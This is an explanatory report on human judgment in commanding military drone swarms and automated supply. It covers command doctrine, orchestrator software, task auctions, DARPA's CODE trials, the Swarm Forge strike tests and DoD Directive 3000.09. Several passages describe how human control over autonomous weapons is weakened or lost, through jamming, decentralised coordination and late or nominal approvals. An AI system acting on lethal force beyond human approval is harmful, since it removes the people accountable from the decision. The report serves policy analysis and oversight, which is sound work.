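# Where human judgment sits in the command of drone swarms and automated military supply

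## The layers of military command and what a person can decide at each

Command and control is the way an armed force decides what to do and makes sure it happens. For most of history, people have done this work at every level. A government authorises an operation, a general gives an order, officers break the order into smaller ones, and someone drives the truck or fires the weapon. Drones and software have begun to change the lower part of that chain. A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another and take their tasks as a group. One person can direct a swarm through an orchestrator, software that turns an order into tasks for many machines and adjusts those tasks as conditions change. Armed forces are also automating more of the supply that keeps the machines working. Software is taking over decisions that a lieutenant or a supply sergeant used to make, while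 the commander above them is still responsible for the result.

### Command and control

Command is the authority and responsibility to decide what a force will do. Control is directing and checking how those decisions are carried out. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) lists responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership as the five elements of command. In the same doctrine, control relies largely on direction and feedback. Orders provide the direction, and the staff uses reports to compare the plan with what is happening.

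The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) similarly separates command from control. It treats command as more of an art and control as more of a science, because control deals with things a staff can measure, such as how fast a column moves or uses up its supplies. Software is good at measurable things, so automation seems likely to enter through control and, at first sight, to leave command untouched. Both doctrines assign command to one individual, never to a headquarters, and the Australian text adds that command depends on actions only humans can perform, whatever the technology.

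The US Army holds that commanders can delegate authority to subordinates but not responsibility. The Australian Defence Force makes commanders accountable for what happens on their watch "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". This rule is already strict when the subordinates are people. Applied to a swarm, it makes a commander accountable for a drone's action even if the commander never saw the video the drone acted on.

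### Mission command and the commander's intent

A superior also has to decide how much to leave to subordinates. The Australian Defence Force describes a spectrum from prescriptive command to mission command. In prescriptive command, the superior gives detailed orders and requires strict compliance. This suits operations in which a miscalculation could be disastrous, but it reacts slowly when events move fast. In mission command, the superior states the purpose and the limits, and subordinates choose how to act. The US Army justifies mission command partly on the grounds that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with the number of them.

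NATO's *AJP-01*, the alliance's capstone doctrine, likewise calls for commanders to minimise restrictions so that subordinates can make timely decisions within the higher commander's intent. A British summary of it, *Key updates in AJP-01, Allied Joint Doctrine, Edition F Version 1*, says mission command relies on trust, mutual understanding and clear communication. There is a separate dispute over whether software can be a party to any of these.

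Real operations mix the two approaches. The Australian doctrine gives the example of the capture of the French village of Hamel in 1918, under Lieutenant General John Monash. Monash wanted to lead with tanks. His subordinates preferred a rolling artillery barrage with the infantry in front, and he agreed because he thought either plan would work. Once the fighting began, he insisted on one plan and one set of orders. His corps took the position in 93 minutes. Monash let his subordinates make the decision they could make as well as he could, but did not let them change the plan on their own where doing so might have put infantry under their own side's shells.

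Mission command depends on the commander's intent. In the Australian version, this is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state; the US Army version has "key tasks" in place of method. Commanders are supposed to write it themselves, in a paragraph or so, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. A subordinate who has lost contact, or who sees an opportunity about to vanish, should depart from the plan as long as they stay within the intent.

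The American manual's model is a letter of April 1864 in which Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up the opposing army and damage the enemy's war resources, left the method to him, and asked to see his plan. Sherman replied six days later with the plan and restated Grant's purpose in his own words. Armies now call this a back-brief, and it matters more than the brevity of the order because it shows the superior how the subordinate understands the order. The Australian Defence Force goes further and makes verification a separate principle of mission command. It calls "set and forget" a fundamental error and recommends "set, follow, check, support and adapt" instead.

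Mission command developed somewhat more gradually than the usual history suggests. The US Army traces it to the Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806, and to the German term *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". Stahel (2025), in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, draws on two German studies to argue that those reforms were only a starting point. In this account, the main change began with a royal order of December 1858, which told generals to oppose premature intervention by superiors. Many officers resisted. The so-called normal-tacticians argued that infantry attacks had become too complicated to leave to local choice, and that troops needed uniform drill if fire and mass were to arrive together. The field manual of 1888 rejected their position, and the term *Auftragstaktik* first appeared in print in the following decade, but the argument continued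 into the twentieth century.

Between the world wars, radio led some German officers to ask whether subordinates still needed so much independence, since a superior could now talk to them directly. The historian Marco Sigg, whose work Stahel summarises, examined three German divisions of the Second World War and found little *Auftragstaktik* at the lower levels, partly because better communications let senior officers lead closely. A 1944 training document put deviation from orders at 5 per cent and adherence at 95. The three divisions were mostly on the defensive, so they are limited evidence, but they suggest that the level at which people decide depends on the quality of communications as well as on doctrine. A commander with live video from every drone can make decisions that used to belong to a sergeant, but loses that ability when the enemy jams the signal.

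### The layers, from the government to the attack

In a hypothetical case, a battalion commander has 40 drones and orders from the brigade to find and stop military vehicles crossing a river at night. People from a village beside the crossing use the same road as the vehicles. Software forecasts what batteries and munitions the drones will use and sends them forward without waiting for a request.

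Several different decisions lie between the government and an explosion on the riverbank. The times below are rough and belong to this case.

| Layer | The decision at the river | Time available | Who traditionally made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political authority and rules of engagement | Whether to use force here at all, against whom, and with what care for civilians | Weeks to days | The government, then senior commanders and their lawyers |
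| Mission order | What to achieve and within what limits: which stretch of river, which hours, how close to the village | Days to hours | The battalion commander, under the brigade's order |
| Orchestrator | Which drones search, which carry weapons, which wait, and when to change that | Minutes to seconds | Staff officers and company commanders, who often had hours |
| Coordination inside the swarm | Which drone covers the gap when another drops out | Seconds | Platoon and section leaders, by voice or radio |
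| Single vehicle | Path, height, when to turn back | Seconds or less | The pilot or driver |
| Attack | Whether to strike this vehicle now | Minutes to seconds | The pilot or gunner, often with an officer's permission |

Leaders at the top make few decisions and have a long time to make them. Political authorities set the rules of engagement, which define when, where and against whom a force may use force. In NATO, all the allies must make a political decision each time the alliance sends its Response Force anywhere. Nobody proposes to automate this layer. However, it can bind the layers below only in general terms. A rule that forbids attacks on civilians does not settle whether a particular truck on a bridge belongs to the army or to a farmer.

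In the mission order, the commander applies the general rule to a particular place by setting engagement limits, which are the area, time, target types, number of attacks and stop conditions within which a machine may use force. The commander must judge how tight to make them. The US Army tells commanders to weigh, among other things, the level of risk, the rules of engagement, the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity, and how far they trust the unit. If there is a village beside the target area, nearly all of these factors favour tighter limits.

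The orchestrator is software that divides a battalion's task among its parts, which officers used to do. An officer could ask whether "stop" meant destroy or whether blocking the road would be enough. Software may or may not request that clarification. It also revises the division constantly, whereas a staff did so once or twice a night, so a person who wanted to approve each version would have to review them continually.

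Below that level, machines coordinate with one another. *Centralized Control Architecture for Human-Supervised Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* defines a swarm as three or more uncrewed platforms that work under one command authority towards a shared objective. It argues for central control with backup command nodes, because decentralised swarms are hard for a human to oversee. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), by contrast, warn in *Meaningful Human Command* that a design which needs a constant link fails when an adversary interferes with that link. Both points apply to the commander at the river. Central control lets the commander oversee the swarm while the signal lasts, but somebody still has to decide beforehand what the drones should do when it is lost.

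Written doctrine for these middle and lower layers is new. The US Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026) describes how the Army fields drones first and revises doctrine as soldiers learn to use them. In March 2026 the Army was still finishing its manual on the tactical use of small drones.

### The layers of supply

Supply has its own layers of command, which operate alongside the others all night. NATO uses "sustainment" to mean providing the personnel, logistics, medical help, engineering, money and contracts that keep a force going. In the American format, sustainment is the fourth of five paragraphs in every order, after situation, mission and execution and before command and signal. The table covers only the part of sustainment that brings goods to the drones.

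| Layer | The decision at the river | Time available | Who traditionally made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock policy | How many batteries and munitions of each type to hold, and where | Months | The defence ministry and senior logistics staff |
| Demand forecast | How much this battalion will use tonight | Days to hours | The battalion's logistics officer |
| Allocation | Who goes short when there is not enough | Hours | The higher commander, on the logistics staff's advice |
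| Transport | Which vehicle goes, by which road, and when | Hours to minutes | The officer in charge of the transport unit |
| Delivery | Whether to finish the run, and what to hand over to whom | Minutes | The driver and the sergeant who receives the load |

These matters are usually clerical, but they also determine what the commander can order. Suppose the previous night's records show that the battalion fired a great deal, so the forecasting software sends forward plenty of munitions and few batteries. By three in the morning, the commander has well-armed drones that cannot stay in the air long enough to take a second look at a truck. Nobody ordered less careful checks, but the person who must approve or reject an attack has to decide within that limit without having had any say in it.

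Allocation is the supply decision that most resembles command, because sending the last crate of batteries to one battalion means refusing it to another. The Australian Defence Force counts allocating resources among the things commanders use their judgment for. A program can make the same choice instantly by applying a rule, and the commander who would once have made it may not find out until the supplies are missing.

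### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate military automation usually sort systems under three labels. With a human in the loop, the machine must stop at a point called an approval gate and wait for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and no person can step in.

Each label describes a person's relation to one decision, but people apply it to a whole system. At the river, the commander may have to approve every attack (in the loop), watch a map of the search areas and redraw them at will (on the loop), and have no part in dispatching batteries (out of the loop). It would be true to say that this force has a human in the loop, but that would leave out most of what matters. Even for attacks, the label needs a closer look, because the orchestrator has already chosen which of the vehicles on the road to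 show the commander.

Official definitions tend to focus on the bottom layer. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That test is reasonable for a weapon, but it does not cover the division of the 40 drones or the batteries.

The label that fits can also change during a single mission. Hepworth and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a self-driving ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes and the commander picks the one with partial cover. Under the order, the vehicle must notify the commander with a recommendation if leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. When dust could reveal its position, the vehicle slows down on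 its own, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message that fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway along the detour.

So the commander was in the loop for the route and on the loop for the slower speed. The order required consultation for the detour, but a gap in radio coverage made that impossible. The late approval changed nothing, though a refusal might still have turned the vehicle round, at the risk of delaying the patient further. The story is fiction, written to illustrate a way of commanding machines, so it isn't evidence of how a real vehicle would behave. But it shows why a recorded approval may not show who made the decision.

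For each layer in both tables, it is more useful to ask whether a person's approval or refusal still changes the outcome. It cannot if it comes after the machine has acted. It changes very little if the person knows only what the machine displays, or if earlier decisions about drones and batteries have left no other option. The answer may well differ between layers, and an approval gate that works in the mission order may be a formality a few seconds before an attack.

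There are three main views on where human judgment belongs. The oldest is that the attack is the decision that counts, so a person must make it every time. Hepworth and colleagues argue for what they call meaningful human command, in which the commander exercises judgment by setting the intent and the limits, and the machines act on their own within them. Other critics care most about what stands between the commander and the swarm. They would keep language-model agents (programs in which a large language model plans the steps and decides what to do next) out of that position, because an order's meaning can change there before a person can approve or reject it.

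## How an order becomes the behaviour of a drone swarm

The battalion commander at the river speaks an order into a headset: "Watch the crossing until four. Stop military vehicles that reach the east bank. Keep armed drones 300 metres from the village, and get my approval before any attack." A company commander could start work on this at once, but the orchestrator must first turn it into instructions that drones can execute. It parses the order into goals and constraints, splits the goals into tasks and allocates the tasks. The drones then coordinate with one another, and the plan changes as their reports arrive. The system may stop and wait for a person at some of these steps, but it continues without waiting at most of them.

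### From words to tasks

For a long time designers avoided the problem of parsing by keeping the vocabulary small. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the example of telling a swarm to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them. Swarms could follow such orders in tests, but only once programmers had defined "red thing" and "protective boundary". They could not follow an order like "take that hill". Other designs gave each drone a library of ready-made behaviours, such as searching or tracking, and the operator picked one. An operator who works this way cannot express much, but has a fair idea of what each choice will do.

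Language models let the commander give orders in ordinary language. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a language model turns a person's intent into records with fixed fields and units. A separate rules engine then checks every consequential action against hard limits before it goes ahead. At the river, such a record might hold the outline of the search area, an end time of 04:00 and a 300-metre exclusion zone around the village. The commander could read these back and correct them before any drone moved, much as Grant could check Sherman's plan.

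Some words are harder to convert. "Military vehicle" has to become a set of shapes that an image-recognition program can tell apart, and "stop" has to become an action. The rules engine can measure the distance to the village, but it cannot check whether the record matches what the commander meant. The GURU design is also some way from battlefield use. It has coordinated 200 aircraft in simulation, and its strongest results come from fluid dynamics and space operations.

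Other people settle part of the order's meaning long before the commander gives it. The British Army's *Strength in swarms*, an account of an allied experiment, says recognition software needs thousands of images before it can reliably identify objects and tell friendly forces from enemy ones. Soldiers at the experiment entered these images, which a drone pilot from the Irish Guards called "a mammoth task". At the river, images like these, which the commander may never have seen, would determine which trucks the software identifies as military.

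Next the orchestrator splits the goals into tasks: search the ford, watch the village road, follow any truck that crosses. Australian, British and American soldiers tried a simple version on Salisbury Plain, where they sent drones to a location and swarming software divided the sector (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). People no longer draw the routes in such a system. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, somebody asked for a flight plan for each one, but no such plans could exist because the drones choose their paths in the air. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the planners had to get used to defining a "box" instead, an area and a period within which the drones may fly. A commander can see and change this box at this step, and it is close to what the engagement limits already contain.

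A commander can read little of what the software produces below the level of tasks. The company Scout AI markets an orchestrator called Fury, which reads each vehicle's technical documentation and writes instructions in that vehicle's own format. An engineer could inspect those instructions, but a battalion commander could not do so during an operation, so any check at this level has to come from other software or from tests done beforehand.

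### Dividing three tasks among three drones

Many swarms allocate tasks by auction. Suppose three drones at the river are free and three tasks need doing. The orchestrator announces one task at a time. Each free drone computes and sends a bid, and the lowest bid wins. In this invented case, the bid is the flight time in minutes plus *w* times the charge the task would use, in tenths of a full battery. The weight *w* reflects how much the battalion values saving batteries compared with saving time. Drone A is the only one with a thermal camera, but it is heavy and drains its battery quickly when it hovers.

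| Drone | Watch the village road | Search the ford | Follow the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 4*w* (6, then 14) | 5 + 2*w* (7, then 11) | 8 + 3*w* (11, then 17) |
| B | 5 + 2*w* (7, then 11) | 4 + 2*w* (6, then 10) | 9 + 2*w* (11, then 15) |
| C | 9 + 2*w* (11, then 15) | 8 + 2*w* (10, then 14) | 3 + 2*w* (5, then 9) |

The first number in each bracket is the bid when *w* is 1, and the second is the bid when *w* is 3.

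At the start of the night, *w* is 1. Drone A wins the first task, the village road, with a bid of 6. Drone B then wins the ford with a bid of 6, and drone C wins the task of following the truck with a bid of 5. The bids total 17, and no other way of sharing out the tasks gives a lower total.

At two o'clock the supply software forecasts a shortage of batteries, and the orchestrator raises *w* to 3. In the new auction, B wins the village road with a bid of 11 against A's 14. A takes the ford with a bid of 11, and C keeps the truck with a bid of 9. These bids total 31, while the old assignment would now total 33. Nobody has given a new order, and the drones are still within every limit the commander set. But the thermal camera has left the village road, where the commander most needs to tell a farmer's truck from an army truck.

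The value of *w* at which the drones swap also depends on the allocation method. This auction moves A off the village road as soon as *w* passes 1.5, whereas a central planner that minimised the total cost would wait until *w* passed 2. Between those values the auction produces a slightly worse plan, because it assigns the village road before considering B's low cost for searching the ford. A commander who approved "an efficient allocation" would unknowingly have approved both methods.

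Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, counts changing a swarm's goals or its members' preferences among the ways a person can control it. That is fair when a person makes the change and can foresee the result, but here a forecast made the change. The commander could have prevented the swap by adding a constraint that only a drone with a thermal camera may watch the village road. This removes B and C from that column of the table, whatever the value of *w*. However, if A fails, the road goes unwatched until somebody relaxes the constraint, so the system should then stop and ask a person for a decision.

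### Four ways of coordinating a swarm

An auction is a form of coordination by consensus, one of four models Scharre describes. The models differ in where the plan is kept, which largely determines what a supervisor can inspect or stop.

| Model | How it works | What a supervisor can inspect | What a supervisor can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One planner collects all the reports and tasks each drone | The whole plan, in one place | Everything, through the planner, while the link holds |
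| Hierarchical | Higher controllers direct squad leaders, which direct their squads | The plan for each squad, and the details if the leader passes them on | One squad or all of them, through the leaders |
| Consensus | Drones exchange votes or bids until they settle on a plan | The rules and weights beforehand, and the result once the drones report it | The drones that a stop message reaches |
| Emergent | Each drone reacts to what its neighbours do | The rules for a single drone beforehand, and the pattern as it forms | The drones that a message reaches; for the others, only limits set in advance |

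Central control needs plenty of bandwidth, and an enemy can cripple the swarm by destroying the planner. Designers can provide for a successor, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention rules under which the drone with the lowest tail number, or the one flying highest, takes over. The swarm then keeps working, but the commander's link has to connect to the new planner before a stop order can get through. Hierarchical control copes better with broken links, but orders take longer to arrive as the swarm grows. Consensus can run on a weak link between drones. Emergent coordination can work without direct messages, so an enemy has none to jam.

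Scharre compares the decentralised models to the American paratroopers scattered over Normandy by a bad airdrop in 1944. The drop wrecked the Allies' detailed plans, but the Germans found it nearly impossible to counter small groups all around them following a simple intent. The drawback, he says, is that people may be unable to predict what such a swarm will do. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli add that this holds even when engineers know exactly what each drone can do, because the difficulty is in predicting how the drones will behave as a group.

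The properties that help a swarm survive tend to weaken supervision. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compared four control architectures on resilience, predictability, human influence, speed and technical sophistication, and found that none was best on all five. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) consider it virtually impossible to keep a person in the loop of a decentralised swarm, and think real-time supervision also suits it poorly. A person can still set limits in advance or review the swarm's actions afterwards.

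The paper's abstract ranks central control with backup nodes first on every metric, but its ratings are more mixed. Even with the backups, central control is rated only "medium" for fault tolerance and robust communications, while decentralised control is rated "high" for both. These ratings are qualitative judgments drawn from other studies, so they cannot settle which is better. They do indicate that a commander who chooses central control because it is easier to supervise gives up some fault tolerance and robustness in communications.

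A swarm can switch models during the night. Scharre thinks the best design would use bandwidth when it is available and fall back on decentralised decisions when it is not. At the river, the commander would then have a complete plan to inspect at midnight. Once jamming started, the swarm would switch to decentralised decisions without the commander's agreement at the time, and the commander would have only the limits set earlier.

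### When the plan changes

The plan keeps going out of date as the drones report changes, such as a truck turning off the road, a drone dropping out or fog covering the ford. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich separate three kinds of on-the-loop supervision: watching in real time, reviewing periodically, which can change only later actions, and setting constraints before the system starts to decide. A commander watching in real time would miss the swap at two o'clock unless they happened to be looking at drone A. A review at three would find it, but only after an hour of poorer pictures.

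According to Scout AI, Fury routinely does this kind of replanning. When one aircraft identifies the target vehicle, the software redirects the others, adjusts their tasks and lines up the next actions. The company says this keeps a human operator "in the loop for supervision", although an operator who only supervises would be on the loop.

The system stops for a person only under conditions that somebody wrote down beforehand. The river order requires approval before an attack but not before moving a camera. An approval gate can also offer more than yes or no. In CODE, a US military research programme, the aircraft recommended actions to a supervisor, who could approve them, reject them or direct the group to collect more data. The third option is valuable at the river because a commander who is unsure about a truck can ask for a second look instead of choosing between attacking it and losing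 it. But a second look requires a working link and drones with enough battery left.

### Trials with the link cut

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) for drones that lose contact with their operators. The agency wanted several aircraft to find, identify and engage targets under established rules of engagement while one mission commander supervised them, according to its *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018). Before CODE, a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission.

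In 2018 DARPA ran three weeks of ground and flight tests in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. At first, a human commander gave them objectives and supervised them. Then communications and satellite navigation failed for extended periods. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the aircraft kept the "mission plan intent" and continued without live human direction. They engaged both planned targets and "pop-up" targets that appeared along the way. In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigershark drones and up to 14 virtual aircraft flew four runs and again met their objectives with communications offline, DARPA (2019) reported. The agency then passed the software to the Navy.

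The trials are good evidence that a group of aircraft can keep coordinating after losing contact with its supervisor, but weak evidence about whether it would attack the right things. The targets and threats in the final demonstration were virtual, and the Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. With the link down, nobody could approve, reject or ask for more data, so the only human judgment applied to a pop-up target was what the commander had put into the plan before take-off.

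### Swarm Forge and the choice of targets

On 8 January 2026, the US military tried a swarm attack with live explosives at Camp Blanding in Florida. Troops launched four first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot normally flies by watching video from an onboard camera, towards a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led the way, and the other three hit their targets almost simultaneously. Officials described it to the news site DefenseScoop as the first such armed swarm on American soil (*U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm*, 2026). The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project for testing ways to fight with AI and against it.

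Public accounts differ on who chose the targets. In the Pentagon's video, a narrator says that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, said that a single operator designated the targets and left the details to the software, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*. A defence official confirmed to DefenseScoop that one operator commanded the drones, but did not specify whether or how they used AI. Both accounts may be true if the lead drone spotted the tanks and the operator then marked them. If the narrator's account is complete, however, the lead drone made a decision that most people would want a human to make.

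Auterion's version is more specific, and it fits what the company has shown elsewhere. In *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, Rozouvan describes how the company demonstrated a swarm of 20 drones at a US-led exercise in late 2025. An operator marked four vehicles on a screen, and the drones then attacked them independently. The operator's mark is therefore the approval gate, and the software controls everything after it, such as which drone attacks which vehicle and from what direction.

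Auterion dates a very similar live-fire test at the same range to 13 January, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. It may be the same event or a repeat. Either way, the test showed that one person can direct three nearly simultaneous strikes on tanks that everyone present knew to be targets. At the river, the hard part comes before the strikes, in working out which trucks are targets.

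### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition for the software layer that the river commander would speak to. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) announced the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offering up to $100 million in awards. Companies had until 25 January to apply. They then had to pass a series of increasingly difficult "sprints", and any company that failed one was eliminated.

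Earlier American efforts were modest by comparison. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that the Navy's SWARM event put about a dozen boats through very simple manoeuvres, and that its LOCUST drones flew choreographed ones. The new software has to handle air, land and sea vehicles from different makers and take orders by voice or text. It must also combine data from the whole fleet in real time, according to NextGen Defense. The guidance, quoted by Breaking Defense, includes the sample order "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a formation that software can check with geometry. Another sample order is for the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The person who gives that order leaves the software to judge what counts as a threat.

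The guidance also requires the orchestrator to work with an intermittent connection. It must give operators a realistic picture of their communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". Suppose the commander's map shows 40 drones in their places, but 15 of them last reported four minutes ago. If the map draws all 40 alike, the commander may believe that an order to stop will reach every one. An accurate map would mark the 15 as out of contact and list what they may do without permission.

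Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, set a higher standard in the DIU announcement. He said the human, "the ethical decision maker", should always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". No display can give the operator that understanding of a drone that has stopped reporting. The written guidance is more realistic because it calls for the software to indicate when the operator has lost control.

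Language models enter the challenge mainly through the first step, parsing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. Two people familiar with the matter said its technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets. The Decoder reports that several defence officials wanted the same limit for generative AI in general. Both accounts rely on unnamed people. The limit is also looser than it sounds, because whatever translates "stop military vehicles" determines what every later program works on, even if it never controls a weapon.

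There are no public results yet. The Pentagon originally planned sprints over about six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, it announced that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results once the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any entrant meets the requirement about false assumptions of control, or how the Pentagon tests for it.

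### What armed forces have fielded

Armies at war mostly use software to coordinate people who fly drones. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. A first-person-view drone still needs three to six people: a pilot, often someone to watch the sensors, an engineer for the explosive, and a commander who decides on the attack. Ukraine connects these crews through Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. Delta now keeps drones out of one another's way, helps crews tell friend from foe, and streams video with AI analysis. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units already use another system, Glaz/Groza.

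These systems do some of an orchestrator's work, but a pilot can usually still decline to carry out the strike. Automation has gone further within individual drones. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine, but it is inconsistent about full autonomy. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from navigation to attack by itself, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Yet it also calls the V2U fully autonomous and says Russia is learning from such systems in combat. The safer reading is that Russia is using single drones that are close to fully autonomous, which is different from using a swarm that divides up targets.

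There is less evidence of fielded swarms. DefenseScoop notes that Israel reportedly used one against Hamas in Gaza in 2021. For China, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's survey cites only a 2018 state-media video of 56 uncrewed boats avoiding obstacles and forming shapes, and a company's 2019 statement that its armed helicopter drones could make coordinated strikes. Both are old and come from parties with a reason to impress, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese forces can do now. The survey also covers two European Union projects, one for border patrol and one for attacking air defences, and a British defence secretary's promise in February 2019 to field swarming drones by the end of that year. The survey, published in 2020, still found no operational swarm anywhere.

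Newer European work is also at the demonstration stage. On 11 December 2025, near Munich, Auterion flew ten drones, built by three manufacturers, that worked from a shared target list, according to SOFREP's *Auterion’s Drone Swarm Demo Shows How Future Wars Will Be Fought*. The flight at least tested a mixed fleet, a difficult problem that is also part of the American challenge.

The United States is buying drones faster than it can connect them. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon planned to order about 60,000 after a competition in September 2026. CSIS finds that each manufacturer ships control software for its own products, and that the services are building overlapping networks on top. In July the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) conceded in *Establishment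 of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* that the country had been "slow to field these capabilities at scale". The memo put a single office in charge of integrating every uncrewed programme.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned headquarters under a four-star officer, and set up a team, Project Agincourt, to prepare it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is meant to link the buying of drones with their use in operations. A memo of 30 November, obtained by DefenseScoop, sets out the schedule (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The team was to direct the services on career fields in robotics by 4 December and is to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December. The Pentagon plans to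 send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

The career fields seem slightly at odds with the orchestrator, which Breaking Defense describes as usable by an ordinary service member without special training. Scharre argued in 2015 that people who control swarms would need training to know when stepping in corrects a mistake and when it makes things worse. Users can give orders more easily in plain speech, but that doesn't teach them what a swarm does when *w* goes from 1 to 3. The new command also needs legislation that Congress has not yet passed. If none comes, according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

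## What the rules require of human judgment, and which layers they leave out

Any new law would add to the Pentagon's existing rules. The main one is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the January 2023 version was still current in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

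The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of one weapon. The Service also explains that, contrary to common misreadings, American policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to control them by hand. The policy calls for people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The commander at the river decides most of that in the mission order. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore find enough human judgment in the hours, the stretch of bank and the 300-metre rule, even if nobody approved the individual attacks. That legal reading does not address the moral case for approving each attack.

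The directive is stricter about what a weapon must do when it reaches its limits. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. If a drone is closing on a truck when its time limit expires and the enemy is jamming its link, it can't ask an operator, so it must break off. The directive also requires displays to make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, much as the orchestrator challenge does.

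### Who selects the target

Most of the other duties depend on who selects the targets. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself is autonomous. It is also "operator-supervised" if its design lets an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

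A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. "Military vehicles that reach the east bank" is also a class of target, not a specific group. The last part of the commander's order requires approval before any attack, so a person selects each truck and the system is semi-autonomous. Without that requirement, the drones would select their own targets and the system would be autonomous, however tight the limits were.

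Which rules apply to the swarm test at Camp Blanding therefore depends on which account of the test is correct. The drones were semi-autonomous if an operator marked the tanks, and autonomous if the lead drone selected them without human confirmation.

### The senior review

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they check the weapon's logic for selecting targets and whether its design accounts for the risk to everything else nearby. They must review a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially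 from those they approved.

Raising *w* from 1 to 3 during the night would hardly count as such a change, because the weight is a setting within an approved design. Replacing the language model that interprets the commander's orders is harder to classify, because the new model might pass every test the old one passed and still interpret "stop" differently.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

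- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed vehicles, against sudden or massed attack, as long as they engage only materiel (equipment);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

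The first exemption is strict. Suppose the river swarm must get approval before attacking while the link holds but can attack new targets without approval once jamming starts, as the aircraft in the CODE trials did. The whole system then needs the senior review, even if the commander never uses the second mode.

The exemption for weapons that defend drones is looser because it does not require a sudden or massed attack. Ten of the river drones could destroy enemy drones that threatened the other thirty, with a person supervising but not approving each shot, and without the three officials ever having reviewed them. The directive does not settle whether those ten could also destroy a jamming truck with a crew inside, since the truck is equipment but an attack on it would kill people.

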